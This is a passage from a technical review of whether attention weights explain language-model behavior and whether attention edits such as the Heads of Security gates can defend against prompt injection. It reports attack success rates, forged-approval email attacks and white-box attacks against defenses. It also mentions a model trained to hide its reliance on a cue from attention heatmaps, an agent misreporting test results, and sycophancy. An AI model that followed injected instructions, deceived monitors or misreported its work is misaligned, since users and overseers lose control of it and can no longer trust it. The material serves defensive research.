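Recurrent networks are prone to the first situation. By the time attention is applied, the hidden state for "was" contains information from the rest of the review, probably including the word "waste", so the model can use either word's hidden state in place of the other. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, attribute this to training a network only to classify texts, which does not push it to keep each hidden state close to its own word. They tried several remedies, such as attaching each word's input vector to its hidden state or also training the network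 to predict masked words. They concluded that such remedies make attention a more credible explanation in recurrent models.

Longer inputs allow more ways to change the attention weights without changing the output. A movie review of average length in Jain and Wallace's data has 179 weights but only one prediction. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 and the prediction to stay the same still leaves 177 independent ways to change them. Keeping a transformer head's output the same is a stricter requirement, because that output is a vector, often with 128 entries. Even so, when a position attends to all of a 1,000-token prompt, its weights can vary in at least 871 independent ways without changing the head's output there.

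### What counts as an explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, disputed what these results prove. One of their points was that "existence does not entail exclusivity", so finding a second explanation for a prediction doesn't make the first one false. The model may well have relied on "waste", even if it could have reached the same verdict through "was".

Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected to how Jain and Wallace altered the weights. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters that it learned together with all the others. Jain and Wallace bypassed those parameters and chose new weights separately for each text, which gave them a lot of freedom to find the weights they were looking for. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that a different set of weights is a serious alternative only if some trained model would produce it.

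They proposed four tests and ran them on the same kind of recurrent network. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalize both misses and false alarms:

| Network | Source of the weights | Diabetes notes | Anemia notes | Movie reviews | Single review sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | Learned | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.902 | 0.831 |
| Recurrent | All equal | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.879 | 0.822 |
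| Simple | All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| Simple | Learned by itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.888 | 0.817 |
| Simple | Taken from the recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 | 0.824 |
| Simple | Taken from a rival model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 | 0.592 |

The first test compared learned attention weights with equal ones. On two news tasks, the results were almost the same (0.964 against 0.960 on one of them). Wiegreffe and Pinter set those tasks aside because changing a model's attention can't show much if the model doesn't need it. The gap was larger for the hospital notes.

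They also trained the network eight times from different random starting points. The eight versions had similar attention weights on single review sentences. On notes without a diabetes diagnosis, the weights varied considerably, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found there less surprising. The result is mixed for the defense of attention, because if retraining alone changes which words get the weight, the weights on those notes were already an unreliable guide to what the model does.

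The lower part of the table shows results for a much simpler network that processed each word on its own. This network did better with the recurrent network's attention weights than with equal weights or weights it had learned itself. The recurrent network had evidently given more weight to words that are useful even out of context.

For the last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete rival model to copy the original's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible. On movie reviews, one rival matched the original's F1 score with an average divergence of 0.62, close to the maximum. So a model can make the same predictions with very different attention weights, although the rivals' weights were generally less extreme than those Jain and Wallace constructed. The simple network performed much worse when guided by the rivals' weights, except on the anemia notes.

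Tutek and Šnajder doubt that the rival models do much to settle whether attention weights explain what a model does. They point out that a rival that copies the original's predictions also copies its mistakes, which may push it toward the same patterns in the data and so toward similar weights. A large difference between the two sets of weights also doesn't show whether the new set is another sensible explanation or an absurd one.

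Some of the disagreement is about what an explanation is for. A plausible explanation makes sense to people, while a faithful one reflects what caused the output, whether or not anyone finds it convincing. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can still support plausible explanations, but that the rival models should concern anyone looking for a single faithful one. Jain and Wallace nearly agree with them on that point, although the two papers' titles suggest otherwise.

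For safety work, a merely plausible explanation can be worse than none. Tutek and Šnajder describe 2019 research in which Pruthi and colleagues trained a model to move attention away from chosen words while staying accurate. A model could therefore rely on a forbidden cue even though its attention heatmap shows little weight on that cue.

All of these models were small classifiers, most of them recurrent, with one or two attention layers close to the final decision. Serrano and Smith warned that attention with many heads might behave differently. The results are a reason to check whether the same is true of large language models, but they don't establish that it is.

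### Attention and influence in transformers

Cunningham and Muça Cirone propose a replacement for raw attention weights. A token's contribution weight is:

c = a × (‖v‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(v, o)

Here a is the attention weight, v is the token's value vector multiplied by the head's output matrix, and o is the output of the head or of the whole attention layer. The middle term compares the sizes of v and o. The last term is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The contributions sum to 1, and a negative contribution means that v points away from o. In the earlier three-token example, the third token's contribution is 0.44, nearly five times its attention weight.

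In Llama-3.1-8B, attention weights alone accounted for 45% of the variation in contributions among tokens after the first, and adding direction raised this to 83%. The first token received 71% of the attention on average but supplied only 14% of the contribution.

To test whether contributions reflect how much a model depends on a token, Cunningham and Muça Cirone set the value vectors of supposedly important tokens to zero in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. On a set of math problems, removing the tokens with the largest contributions harmed the models' predictions more than removing those with the most attention, at every removal rate. These tests excluded attention sinks. When sinks could also be removed, choosing tokens by attention made the models collapse immediately, so high attention weights did mark tokens that the models depend on, even if those tokens hold little content.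 Contribution weights are also limited because they describe the output of only one layer, which later layers may or may not use.

Attention weights also can't be negative, so they don't show whether a word counts for or against the model's answer. If a restaurant review praises the service and condemns the food, both phrases may receive high weights, although they push the verdict in opposite directions. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) removed the word or image region with the highest weight and measured the model's confidence in its original answer. Confidence rose in 31% of restaurant and business reviews, 28% of news stories and 40% of questions about images, which means that the removed item had counted against the answer in those cases. Multiplying each weight by its gradient before choosing the top item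 cut these rates to 2%, 3% and 6%. Their models for the image questions included transformers.

A small transformer trained on number theory gives an unusually clear case because researchers know what its inputs mean. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained it on elliptic curves, a family of equations. The model used 128 numbers describing a curve, a₁ to a₁₂₈, to predict whether the curve's rank, a measure of how rich its rational solutions are, was 0 or 1. It was right about 99% of the time. To find out which inputs mattered, Konda copied the internal state at one position from a run on a rank-0 curve into a run on a rank-1 curve and measured how far the output moved toward the rank-0 answer. An effect of 1 means the output moved all the way.

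| Input | Attention weight in one first-layer head | Average effect over 200 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| a₃₁ | below 0.01 | 0.034 |
| a₁₃ | 0.095 | 0.031 |
| a₁₉ | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| a₁₁ | 0.101 | below 0.01 |

The most influential input, a₃₁, received almost no attention, while a₁₁, which received the most of any input in the table, wasn't among the ten most influential. These attention figures come from one of four heads, so a₃₁ may have received more attention in the others. The effects are also all small, as expected when the evidence is spread over many inputs. The weights were still informative about which kind of input mattered. The prime-numbered inputs determine all the others, and 198 of 200 first-layer heads across 50 trained models favored them.

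The same gap appears when a model says a word that its prompt forbids, a failure that an operator might well try to fix by steering. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) found that when the model was strongly inclined to say the word, "Do not" received 0.6% of the attention whether the model obeyed or disobeyed. The forbidden word received 1.1% when the model disobeyed and 1.2% when it obeyed. These averages would not have distinguished the failures from the successes, though they could hide a difference in a few important heads.

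Two smaller results also support the objection. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five kinds of message given to a model whose behavior had broken down, and the kind that drew the most attention had no effect on behavior. The comparison used 36 matched cases and one layer. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied a transformer for tables of data. They found two first-layer heads with equally concentrated attention, but only one mattered much when they ablated it.

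### Patterns that predict behavior without producing it

A poor causal explanation may still be useful for prediction. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of parentheses. In the training data, every string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses was also properly nested, so a model could judge every string correctly either by counting or by checking the nesting. They then tested the models on strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers in the wrong order, to see which rule each model had learned.

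In some models, attention from the final position differed between places where closing parentheses had outnumbered opening ones and places where they hadn't. Models that showed this pattern on familiar strings usually applied the nesting rule to the unfamiliar ones. The pattern looked like part of the mechanism, since an excess of closing parentheses breaks the rule.

Li and colleagues then replaced the weights in every head with equal ones. Models with heads that always gave more weight to the places that broke the rule became less accurate on the unfamiliar strings. A more common type of head gave more weight to either the violations or the other places, depending on how the string ended, and models with that type became more accurate. Their attention pattern had predicted use of the nesting rule, even though it made them less accurate at applying it. In a second experiment, with 79 models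 that turned English statements into questions, another attention pattern predicted the models' grammar, but removing it had essentially no effect on their behavior.

These are toy tasks, and finding the correlation took a large population of similar models, which nobody has for a commercial chatbot. Ablation also has pitfalls. Still, the experiment helps distinguish two uses of attention that are easy to confuse, predicting a model's behavior and changing it. The absence of the common pattern would have been a decent warning that a model was likely to follow the wrong rule, but an operator who strengthened the pattern for that reason would probably have made the models worse.

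### From explanation to control

Editing attention weights can work even if the original weights don't explain what the model does. A head multiplies its values by the attention weights, so changing the weights can change the output, which answers the charge that editing them only treats a symptom. Making the change and observing the result is a causal test. PASTA, for example, made LLaMA-7B prefer new facts to old ones, and its success didn't depend on anyone's interpretation of an attention heatmap.

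When Jain and Wallace shuffled attention weights, they were editing attention, and the output often changed little, so attention steering would have been a weak tool in many of their classifiers. Language models probably differ because of their architecture. A recurrent classifier's hidden states have already exchanged information before attention is applied, whereas positions in a transformer exchange information only through attention. Editing attention across many layers of a transformer therefore changes that exchange. An edit confined to the last few layers may still have little effect, because by then the positions have already exchanged information.

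The immediate effect of an edit also depends on the values. Raising one token's weight changes the head's output by:

(new weight − old weight) × (token's value − average value of the other tokens)

A token's original attention weight is not enough to predict how much raising it will change the output, or whether the change will help. The change equals the increase in weight times the difference between the token's value and the average of the other tokens' values, weighted by their relative attention. With values of 1, 2 and 10, raising the third token's weight from 0.090 to 0.212 changes the output by 0.122 × (10 − 1.27), or about 1.07. If all three values had been 10, the same edit would not have changed the output. If the token's value works against the behavior the operator wants, as the most attended items often did in the tests by Liu and colleagues, raising its weight can make the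 behavior worse.

Attention weights are therefore a poor guide to what an operator should edit. PASTA largely avoids this problem because it chooses heads by their effect on a task, and InstABoost largely avoids it when users tune the multiplier on examples. SpotLight is more vulnerable because the strength of its edit depends on the instruction's share of attention. A 5% share may be enough if the instruction's value vectors are large and distinctive, but a 50% share may have little effect if they resemble those of the other tokens. The rule-based theory behind InstABoost has a similar weakness because it assumes that each rule's influence is its attention weight times a fixed scale. The contributions that Cunningham and Muça Cirone measured in Llama don't fit that assumption. Gradients with respect to the attention weights are a better guide because they estimate the effect of a small edit,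 although they may be badly wrong about an edit as large as PASTA's.

The weights are also not proof that an edit worked for the stated reason. After steering, a heatmap will show more attention on the instruction, but the edit guarantees that, so the heatmap only confirms that the edit was applied. The real cause may be that other text or the attention sink lost weight, as in Das's experiment. In SEKA's tests on one model, random directions worked nearly as well as the learned ones, which is another reason for caution. A more informative check is to take the same amount of weight from the same competing tokens and give it to an irrelevant passage. If the model then obeys the instruction just as well, the extra attention to the instruction wasn't what fixed the failure.

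## The view that attention edits suit only some failures

An attention edit can change a model's behavior even when the original weights explain that behavior poorly, so an operator still has to decide when to use one. A third position is that these edits suit only failures that meet two conditions. First, the failure must be one of routing, meaning that the model has the information and ability it needs but is directed by the wrong part of its input. Otherwise, moving attention gives the model nothing useful to work with. Second, someone outside the model must already know which part should direct it. Otherwise, the operator has to guess where attention belongs, and heatmaps are a poor basis for guessing.

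Prompt injection appears to meet both conditions. When a user asks for a summary of a web page that contains a planted command, the model can write the summary, and the application can identify which tokens came from the page because it fetched them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the aim as letting a model take information from untrusted content without letting that content change the model's goals or permissions. The survey lists attention that accounts for a token's source as one possible approach. The best evidence for that approach so far is Heads of Security (HoS), the defense that Shilov and colleagues released in October 2026.

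### Is prompt injection a routing failure?

During a prompt injection attack, the last token's attention in certain heads shifts from the user's instruction to the injected one. *Attention Tracker* (2024) named this the distraction effect and used it to detect injections.

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested whether the attention shift occurs when an injection succeeds or merely when one is present. They ran 2,000 attacks on each of two open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, and compared several detection methods. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The attention shift scored 0.949 on Qwen and 0.887 on Gemma for successful attacks, but only 0.691 and 0.636 for failed ones. A classifier trained to recognize injections from the model's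 internal state scored higher on failed attacks (0.898 and 0.980) than on successful ones (0.637 and 0.821).

An injected instruction can therefore be detectable in a model's internal state without controlling the model's behavior, and attention is a better indicator of whether it has control. We would expect this pattern from a routing failure, but it doesn't prove one. A model has to draw on an instruction somehow to follow it, so the shift in attention could be a by-product of a decision made elsewhere in the model.

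The signal is also fragile. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested the same detector on part of AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks with planted injections, and found that it performed close to chance for most model families. They attribute this to the long, structured outputs that an agent's tools return. The detector computes the instruction's share of the total attention to instruction and data, and a long output can lower that share even when it contains no attack. This is a problem for using attention to detect attacks, but it matters less for a defense that always treats outside text differently, whether or not it contains an attack.

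*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides evidence for the second condition. Chat systems put tags around each piece of text to show whether it came from the user, a tool or the model itself. Ye and colleagues trained classifiers on the internal states that these tags produce, using identical web text inside every tag so that the classifiers could learn nothing else. They then tested the classifiers on a conversation about gardening. For passages in the style of the model's private reasoning, the classifiers gave a reasoning score of 85% with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the tags attributed the whole conversation to the user.

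The text's style had overridden its tag. In 1,000 attacks on agents, the success rate rose from 2% when the model's internal representation of the injected text least resembled that of user text to 70% when it most resembled it. The application tags the text with its correct source, but the tag has little effect inside the model. This also complicates the diagnosis, because some of the fault lies in how the model represents the source, not only in where its heads attend.

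### How Heads of Security works

The application first assigns every token to one of three channels. The trusted channel holds the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's own output. The untrusted channel holds outside content, such as the web pages and emails that tools return. The template channel holds the markers that separate turns and the first token in the context, which usually serves as the attention sink.

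Each head then has a separate gate for every pair of channels. One member of the pair is the channel of the position that attends, and the other is the channel of the token it attends to, so three channels give nine gates. The gate is σ(g) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ), where g is a number set by training, and it always lies between 0 and 1. The head adds the gate's logarithm to the attention logit:

new logit = q·k/√d + log σ(g)

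This multiplies the token's weight by σ(g) before renormalizing. Suppose a head puts 0.45 of its attention on the user's request, 0.45 on a command in an email and 0.10 on template tokens. With gates of 1, 0.1 and 0.9, the products are 0.45, 0.045 and 0.09, which total 0.585. Dividing by that total gives the request 0.77 of the attention, the email's command 0.08 and the template tokens 0.15.

Setting all three gates to the same value leaves the attention weights unchanged. If every gate were 0.1, for example, each weight would shrink tenfold and renormalizing would restore the original values. Training can therefore start with every gate at 0.731 without changing the model. For the same reason, a prompt whose tokens all belong to one channel would be processed exactly as before. In practice the match is close but not exact, because real prompts also contain template tokens and GPT-OSS-20B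 has a built-in sink with its own gates.

With nine gates on each of its 5,120 attention heads, Llama-3.3-70B has 46,080 trained numbers, compared with 70 billion parameters in the whole model. SecAlign, the fine-tuned defense that Shilov and colleagues used for comparison, trains 349 million parameters on the same model.

HoS uses the training recipe from *Meta-SecAlign* (2025). Each example contains a user's instruction, data with a second instruction planted in it, and an answer to each instruction. Direct preference optimization, a standard training method, then makes the model favor the answer to the user more strongly than it did originally. The recipe uses the model's own answers and varies the position of the planted instruction, so that training changes as little else as possible. Meta-SecAlign applies this training to matrices added throughout the model, while HoS applies it only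 to the gates.

The gates are fixed before anyone uses the model. An operator of HoS supplies only the labels, whereas someone applying PASTA or InstABoost chooses a span and a strength by hand. Evidence for HoS therefore does not necessarily support steering that is set by hand.

### Learned gates against one setting for all heads

In an appendix, Shilov and colleagues show how much training the gates matters. They replaced the trained gates in GPT-OSS-20B with one untrained value that reduced attention to untrusted tokens equally in every head and layer. The table gives the percentage of tasks the model completed under attack and the percentage of attacks that succeeded. AgentDyn is a harder benchmark of the same kind as AgentDojo.

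| Setting | AgentDojo: tasks | AgentDojo: attacks | AgentDyn: tasks | AgentDyn: attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 53.6 | 23.8 | 47.3 | 38.2 |
| Untrusted weight × 0.24 in all heads | 60.8 | 11.1 | 50.5 | 24.3 |
| Untrusted weight × 0.09 in all heads | 50.8 | 1.5 | 31.6 | 5.0 |
| Untrusted weight × 0.04 in all heads | 22.6 | below 0.4 | 2.7 | below 0.4 |
| Learned gates, mildest training | 64.6 | 3.4 | 50.2 | 8.9 |
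| Learned gates, strongest training | 59.6 | 1.1 | 38.8 | 0.9 |

(The multipliers apply before renormalizing.)

Mild uniform suppression works better than no defense, but suppression strong enough to stop nearly all the attacks leaves the model unable to use the documents it needs. Learned gates avoid much of that loss because some heads keep access to the untrusted text. In both models, most heads paid less attention to untrusted tokens, while a minority paid more.

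Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, made a single setting work across all heads by fine-tuning the whole model along with it. The setting consists of one learned bias for each pair of sources, added to the attention logits. On four sets of injections, attacks on LLaMA-3-8B succeeded less than 1% of the time. With the bias switched off, attacks succeeded 68% to 90% of the time, compared with 17% to 33% for the original model.

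The retrained model clearly depended on the bias. However, fine-tuning without source labels had already cut attack success rates to between 0.3% and 8.6%, so most of the gain did not require the attention edit. The edit mattered more against one attack that used full knowledge of the model, which succeeded 20% of the time against fine-tuning alone and 1.6% of the time against the full design.

Their training data also made the task easier than it would be in practice. They labeled only the planted command as untrusted and treated the rest of the document as trusted. A real application would have to label the whole document as untrusted, and Zhang, Huang and Gu acknowledge that their model then suppresses the document's legitimate content too.

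### Resistance to attack

Shilov and colleagues compared HoS with SecAlign and *ASIDE* (2025). ASIDE rotates the initial vectors of data tokens by 90 degrees to set them apart from instructions. It too relies on the deployer to specify which text is data.

Their main test used adaptive attackers, which were language models trained on feedback about which attempts succeeded. Each figure is the highest success rate, in percent, that any attacker reached on 100 goals kept out of training:

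| Model under attack | No defense | SecAlign | HoS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning effort | 97 | 85 | 10 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning effort | 100 | 82 | 36 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99 | 82 | 1 |

HoS did much better than SecAlign in every row, though its margin depends on the setting. The headline figure of 10% doesn't apply to every setting, since the figure was 36% for a model that reasons only briefly.

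The 10% came from an attacker trained against SecAlign. The one trained against HoS itself at medium effort reached only 3%. It succeeded in 3.2% of its attempts against HoS during training, so it had few successes to learn from. Low rates like these may partly reflect attackers that learned little in training, and a better-trained one could succeed more often.

White-box attackers, who can inspect the model's parameters and gates, got further. Using a method developed specifically against HoS, the researchers needed about three times as much computation to break half of the GPT-OSS test cases as they needed for the undefended model or SecAlign. With the full computing budget on InjecAgent, a benchmark of injected tool commands, the attack broke 90% of cases with HoS, 95% with no defense and 100% with SecAlign. On Llama, it broke 7 of 20 cases with HoS, 6 with SecAlign and 12 with no defense.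 HoS slowed these attacks on GPT-OSS, but anyone with the model's parameters and enough computing power should expect to succeed.

### Ordinary use

The clearest advantage of HoS over fine-tuning is that it leaves ordinary abilities alone. Shilov and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B standard tests with worked examples in the prompt, all marked as trusted. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

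| Test | No defense | SecAlign | HoS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math, 1 example | 93.7 | 2.0 | 93.2 |
| General knowledge (MMLU), 5 examples | 82.8 | 28.4 | 82.4 |
| Harder general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), 5 examples | 56.3 | 16.1 | 54.8 |

Without examples, all three versions scored about the same. SecAlign failed by answering one of the examples instead of the final question. When the researchers put each MMLU example in its own turn of a conversation, SecAlign's score recovered to 81.7%, so the format had caused the low score, not a loss of knowledge. ASIDE also did poorly with examples, scoring 52.1% on MMLU-Pro with GPT-OSS-20B, against 68.3% with no defense and 67.2% with HoS.

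SecAlign had similar trouble in conversations. In one test, each of three turns contained a separate task, and one turn also contained untrusted data. When the data came in the second turn, SecAlign completed only 43% of the second tasks, while HoS stayed close to the original model's 97% to 100%. In one conversation, the user asked about Thai food and then how to prepare a food named in the data, chocolate chip cookies. SecAlign gave a recipe for pad thai, and it went back to the pad thai when the user next asked why it is a bad idea to give a mouse a cookie.

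Shilov and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each method can change. Both learned from single-turn examples, but SecAlign, which adjusts millions of parameters, could learn behavior specific to that format much more easily than a method that adjusts only tens of thousands of gates. They think more varied training data might prevent SecAlign's failures. Still, their explanation is a good argument for a narrow edit when training data are limited.

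### What the gates cost

The losses appear in agents. These are the percentages for Llama-3.3-70B, with task completion measured without an attack. WASP tests agents that browse websites.

| Benchmark | Measure | No defense | SecAlign | HoS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Tasks completed | 53.7 | 67.0 | 58.5 |
| AgentDojo | Attacks that succeeded | 23.1 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| AgentDyn | Tasks completed | 33.7 | 41.7 | 18.3 |
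| AgentDyn | Attacks that succeeded | 18.5 | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| WASP | Tasks completed | 66.5 | 62.7 | 62.2 |
| WASP | Attacks that succeeded | 7.6 | 2.4 | 1.4 |

(ASIDE, in the version that the researchers adapted to GPT-OSS-20B, completed only 9 of 95 AgentDojo tasks, mostly because it failed to call the tools.)

On AgentDyn, HoS cut the number of tasks that Llama completed by almost half. The GPT-OSS gates that produced the 10% headline result also lowered completion on AgentDyn, from 58.3% to 41.7%. The most mildly trained gates kept completion at 55.0% but let 8.9% of the benchmark's fixed attacks through, so an operator has to choose between the best security figure and the best utility figure.

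The benchmark's design suggests a reason. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 tasks that each require the agent to act on at least one helpful instruction from outside content, such as a checkout page that asks the shopper to log in first. A defense that stops the agent from following instructions in outside content would be expected to fail some of these tasks. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because AgentDyn's tasks are also about twice as long as AgentDojo's, and SecAlign, a defense with the same aim, completed more of them than the undefended model did. Rerunning the tasks with the helpful instructions moved into the user's request would show whether having them in outside content causes the failures.

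The gates also made the model worse at reporting attacks. In another test, GPT-OSS-20B had to summarize emails and flag any injected instructions. The researchers ran it with all the gates active and then with only some of them:

| Gates in use | Injections flagged | Injections obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0% | 0.86% |
| Only those that turn heads away from untrusted text | 3.6% | 0.31% |
| Only those that turn heads toward untrusted text | 28.2% | 0.32% |
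| All (HoS) | 3.1% | 0.37% |

A model that ignores an injection without mentioning it leaves its operator unaware of the attack. With the gates in the third row, flagging rose to about 2.5 times its original level, and obedience fell as far as it did with the full defense. But the model rarely obeyed these injections to begin with, so the test provides little evidence about whether those gates alone would withstand a stronger attacker.

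Fine-tuning can have the same drawback. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) found in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that SecAlign lowered Llama's flagging rate from 89.8% to 54.6% on a similar task.

### Where a label of the source is not enough

HoS enforces a boundary that someone else has to draw. An application can draw it automatically around tool outputs, but that boundary may be too coarse. For example, AgentDojo includes a request to pay a bill stored in a file, and the agent has to use the account number in that file. If an attacker has changed the number, the agent can send the money to the wrong account without obeying any planted command. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes the general point that hostile data can corrupt the details an agent passes to its tools even when the agent follows no outside instruction.

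Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian go further and argue that separating instructions from data is the wrong goal for many agents. In their example, an email requests a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. The statement is a claim rather than a command, and it may be true. If the agent can't check it, a genuine approval and a forged one look identical, so the agent must pay both requests with the same probability p. It then wrongly pays forged requests at rate p and wrongly refuses genuine ones at rate 1 − p. These error rates sum to 1 whatever the agent does with its attention. A signature that the agent can verify, or a question to the user, would let it distinguish the two.

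They also showed that this weakness can be exploited in practice. An automated attacker refined emails to make an unauthorized action look approved. The refined emails succeeded in 96.7% of cases against an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 0.67% for the unrefined emails.

Shilov and colleagues accept much of this. They recommend HoS only where outside content is meant purely as data, and note that some legitimate tasks, such as installing software, require following outside instructions. They also exclude models that use only linear attention, a faster design with no separate weight for each pair of tokens, because the gates work by multiplying those weights.

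The separation is also incomplete. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that perfect prevention is impossible in models that handle instructions and data in one shared representation without enforced separation. HoS has a form of enforcement, since an attacker can't change the labels it uses. But its gates never close fully, and untrusted content still enters the same running state as everything else, so the proof may still apply to HoS.

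### Which failures come with a label

HoS changes very little when a prompt contains only trusted text. This protects ordinary use, but it also means HoS can't correct failures that occur with such prompts. Its usefulness for any other safety problem depends on whether an operator could mark, before the model answers, which text should lose or gain influence.

Some failures besides prompt injection pass this test. A developer knows where the system prompt is, so if a rule in it loses influence during a long conversation, the text that needs more attention is already labeled. In the recordings Das used to steer a model toward one speaker, the target speaker's words can also be labeled if other software can tell the voices apart.

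Jailbreaks generally don't pass, because the harmful request comes from the user, whose text the model is supposed to follow. Zhang, Huang and Gu reported that their design cut jailbreak success to 0% on three models, from as high as 41%. They had placed the jailbreak text in the untrusted channel, however, so the label did the work that a defense would normally have to do. Marking all user text as untrusted would stop the jailbreaks and make the assistant useless. (Some attention-based jailbreak defenses try to manage without a label.)

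Attention edits are less suited to keeping a model from sharing harmful knowledge. If a user directly asks for instructions to make a weapon, the model draws the answer from its training rather than from a passage in the prompt. An operator can increase attention to a rule in the system prompt that forbids the topic, but the model still has to recognize that the request falls under the rule.

Deception is harder to classify because the same false statement can have different causes. Suppose a coding agent reports that its program passed every test when the log shows a failure. The label "test log" is available whatever the cause. If the agent lost track of the log in a long session, this is a routing failure, and more attention to the log might well fix the report. If the agent used the log and misreported it anyway, it already had the information, so this isn't a routing failure, and extra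 attention could even help it write a more convincing lie.

Bad goals meet neither condition. They would affect what a model does with any text, including its user's instructions, and no source label identifies them. Gates could still help if an attacker's document prompted the model to act on such a goal and arrived through a channel the operator had marked as untrusted.

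## Whether unwanted behaviors come from where the model looks

When a model ignores a rule or gives in to a user's mistake, its attention has often changed too. That change may be the original cause of the failure, or it may carry the effect of an earlier problem to the output. Editing attention corrects the original cause only in the first case. In the second, the edit can still block that effect, but the earlier problem remains and may affect the output by another path.

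A long document can dilute a rule's share of attention without changing the rule's key or the current position's query. In that case, nothing before the attention step has gone wrong, and biasing attention toward the rule's tokens restores their lost share.

A rule can also lose attention because the model's state at the current position has changed, so the query computed from it no longer matches the rule's key. The low weight is then correct for that state, and the fault lies in whatever changed the state. A heatmap can look the same in both cases, so a drop in attention to a safety rule during a jailbreak could have either explanation.

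### Wrong answers under harm pressure

In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced the source of what they call harm pressure in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answers a simple two-choice question correctly, but often picks the wrong option if the user first announces a plan to do harm with the answer. Adding a statement of harmful intent to each of the team's 129 questions lowered accuracy from 100% to 48.1%.

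A score of 48.1% is about what guessing between two options would give. A model that always withheld the correct answer would score close to zero. The result therefore looks more like interference with the answering mechanism than a consistent policy of giving wrong answers, although such a policy might apply to only some questions.

To find the interference, the team broke the model's internal states down into features. A feature is a direction in the internal state that tends to be active for one recognizable kind of content, such as a harmful request. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, had developed a method for explaining attention patterns through interactions between features. If a query and a key are each a sum of contributions from features, their product splits into one term for every pair:

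logit ≈ sum over all pairs (i, j) of (query part of feature i) · (key part of feature j)

A positive term raises attention and a negative term lowers it. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, certain heads attend to the correct option and carry its letter forward. They attend to it because a query feature for needing an answer interacts positively with a key feature that marks an option as correct.

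In 93% of cases, the model still represented the right option as correct despite the harmful context. The correct-answer feature was weaker than usual but still more active on that option. When the model answered wrongly, the heads that choose the answer had often attended more to the wrong option, so the error had already happened before a later part of the model could reverse their choice.

The interference came from a feature the team named "refuse and redirect", which is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. On the query side, this feature interacted negatively with harm-detection features on the key side, 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random feature pairs. Its interaction with the correct-answer feature was negligible. So the refusal feature lowered attention to text that the model represented as harmful, which in these questions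 evidently included the correct option.

Some invented numbers show how this could produce near-random answers. The last column counts only the attention that the two options receive:

| Situation | Logit of correct option | Logit of wrong option | Share to correct option |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful intent | 2.0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Harmful intent, refusal feature active | 2.0 − 2.5 = −0.5 | 0 − 0.3 = −0.3 | 0.45 |
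| Harmful intent, refusal feature removed | 2.0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Harmful intent, bias of 2 on the correct option | −0.5 + 2 = 1.5 | −0.3 | 0.86 |

The actual repair resembled the third row. Steering the model's state away from the refuse-and-redirect feature raised accuracy to 93%. Applying the same steering only to the queries of some middle-layer heads worked equally well, and attention moved back to the correct options. Attention had therefore shifted away from those options, and this shift seems to explain most of the feature's effect on accuracy. But the team corrected it upstream of the attention weights, by changing the refusal signal that had distorted the queries.

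A direct attention edit, as in the fourth row, might also have worked, though Goel and colleagues did not report trying one. But the operator would have to know the correct option to decide where to add the bias. Steering the refusal feature doesn't require this, because the heads can find the correct option once the interference is gone.

Working from the key side was harder. Reducing the harm-detection feature on the correct option did not reliably restore accuracy. Increasing it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%, but this required steering more layers, including earlier ones. Goel and colleagues suggest that harm detection is spread over many layers. They also found that the refusal feature interacts with parts of the internal state that their features don't capture, so their account of the mechanism is incomplete.

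The behavior emerged during post-training, which turns the base model into an assistant. The base model answered all 129 questions correctly even with the harmful statements, so post-training either created the mechanism or extended an existing one to multiple-choice questions. The team found similar interactions when users described medical symptoms or asked for help with a fake invoice.

Restoring accuracy is also debatable as a safety fix, since the repaired model helps someone who has just announced a harmful purpose. A developer would probably want the model to refuse openly rather than give a right or wrong answer. Anthropic presented the work as preliminary, and it covers one model and one artificial format. Still, few other studies trace an unwanted attention shift this far back.

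### More attention to the image

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to put agreement with its user ahead of accuracy. It seems a natural target for attention steering, because one plausible cause is that the model attends too much to the user's objection and too little to the evidence.

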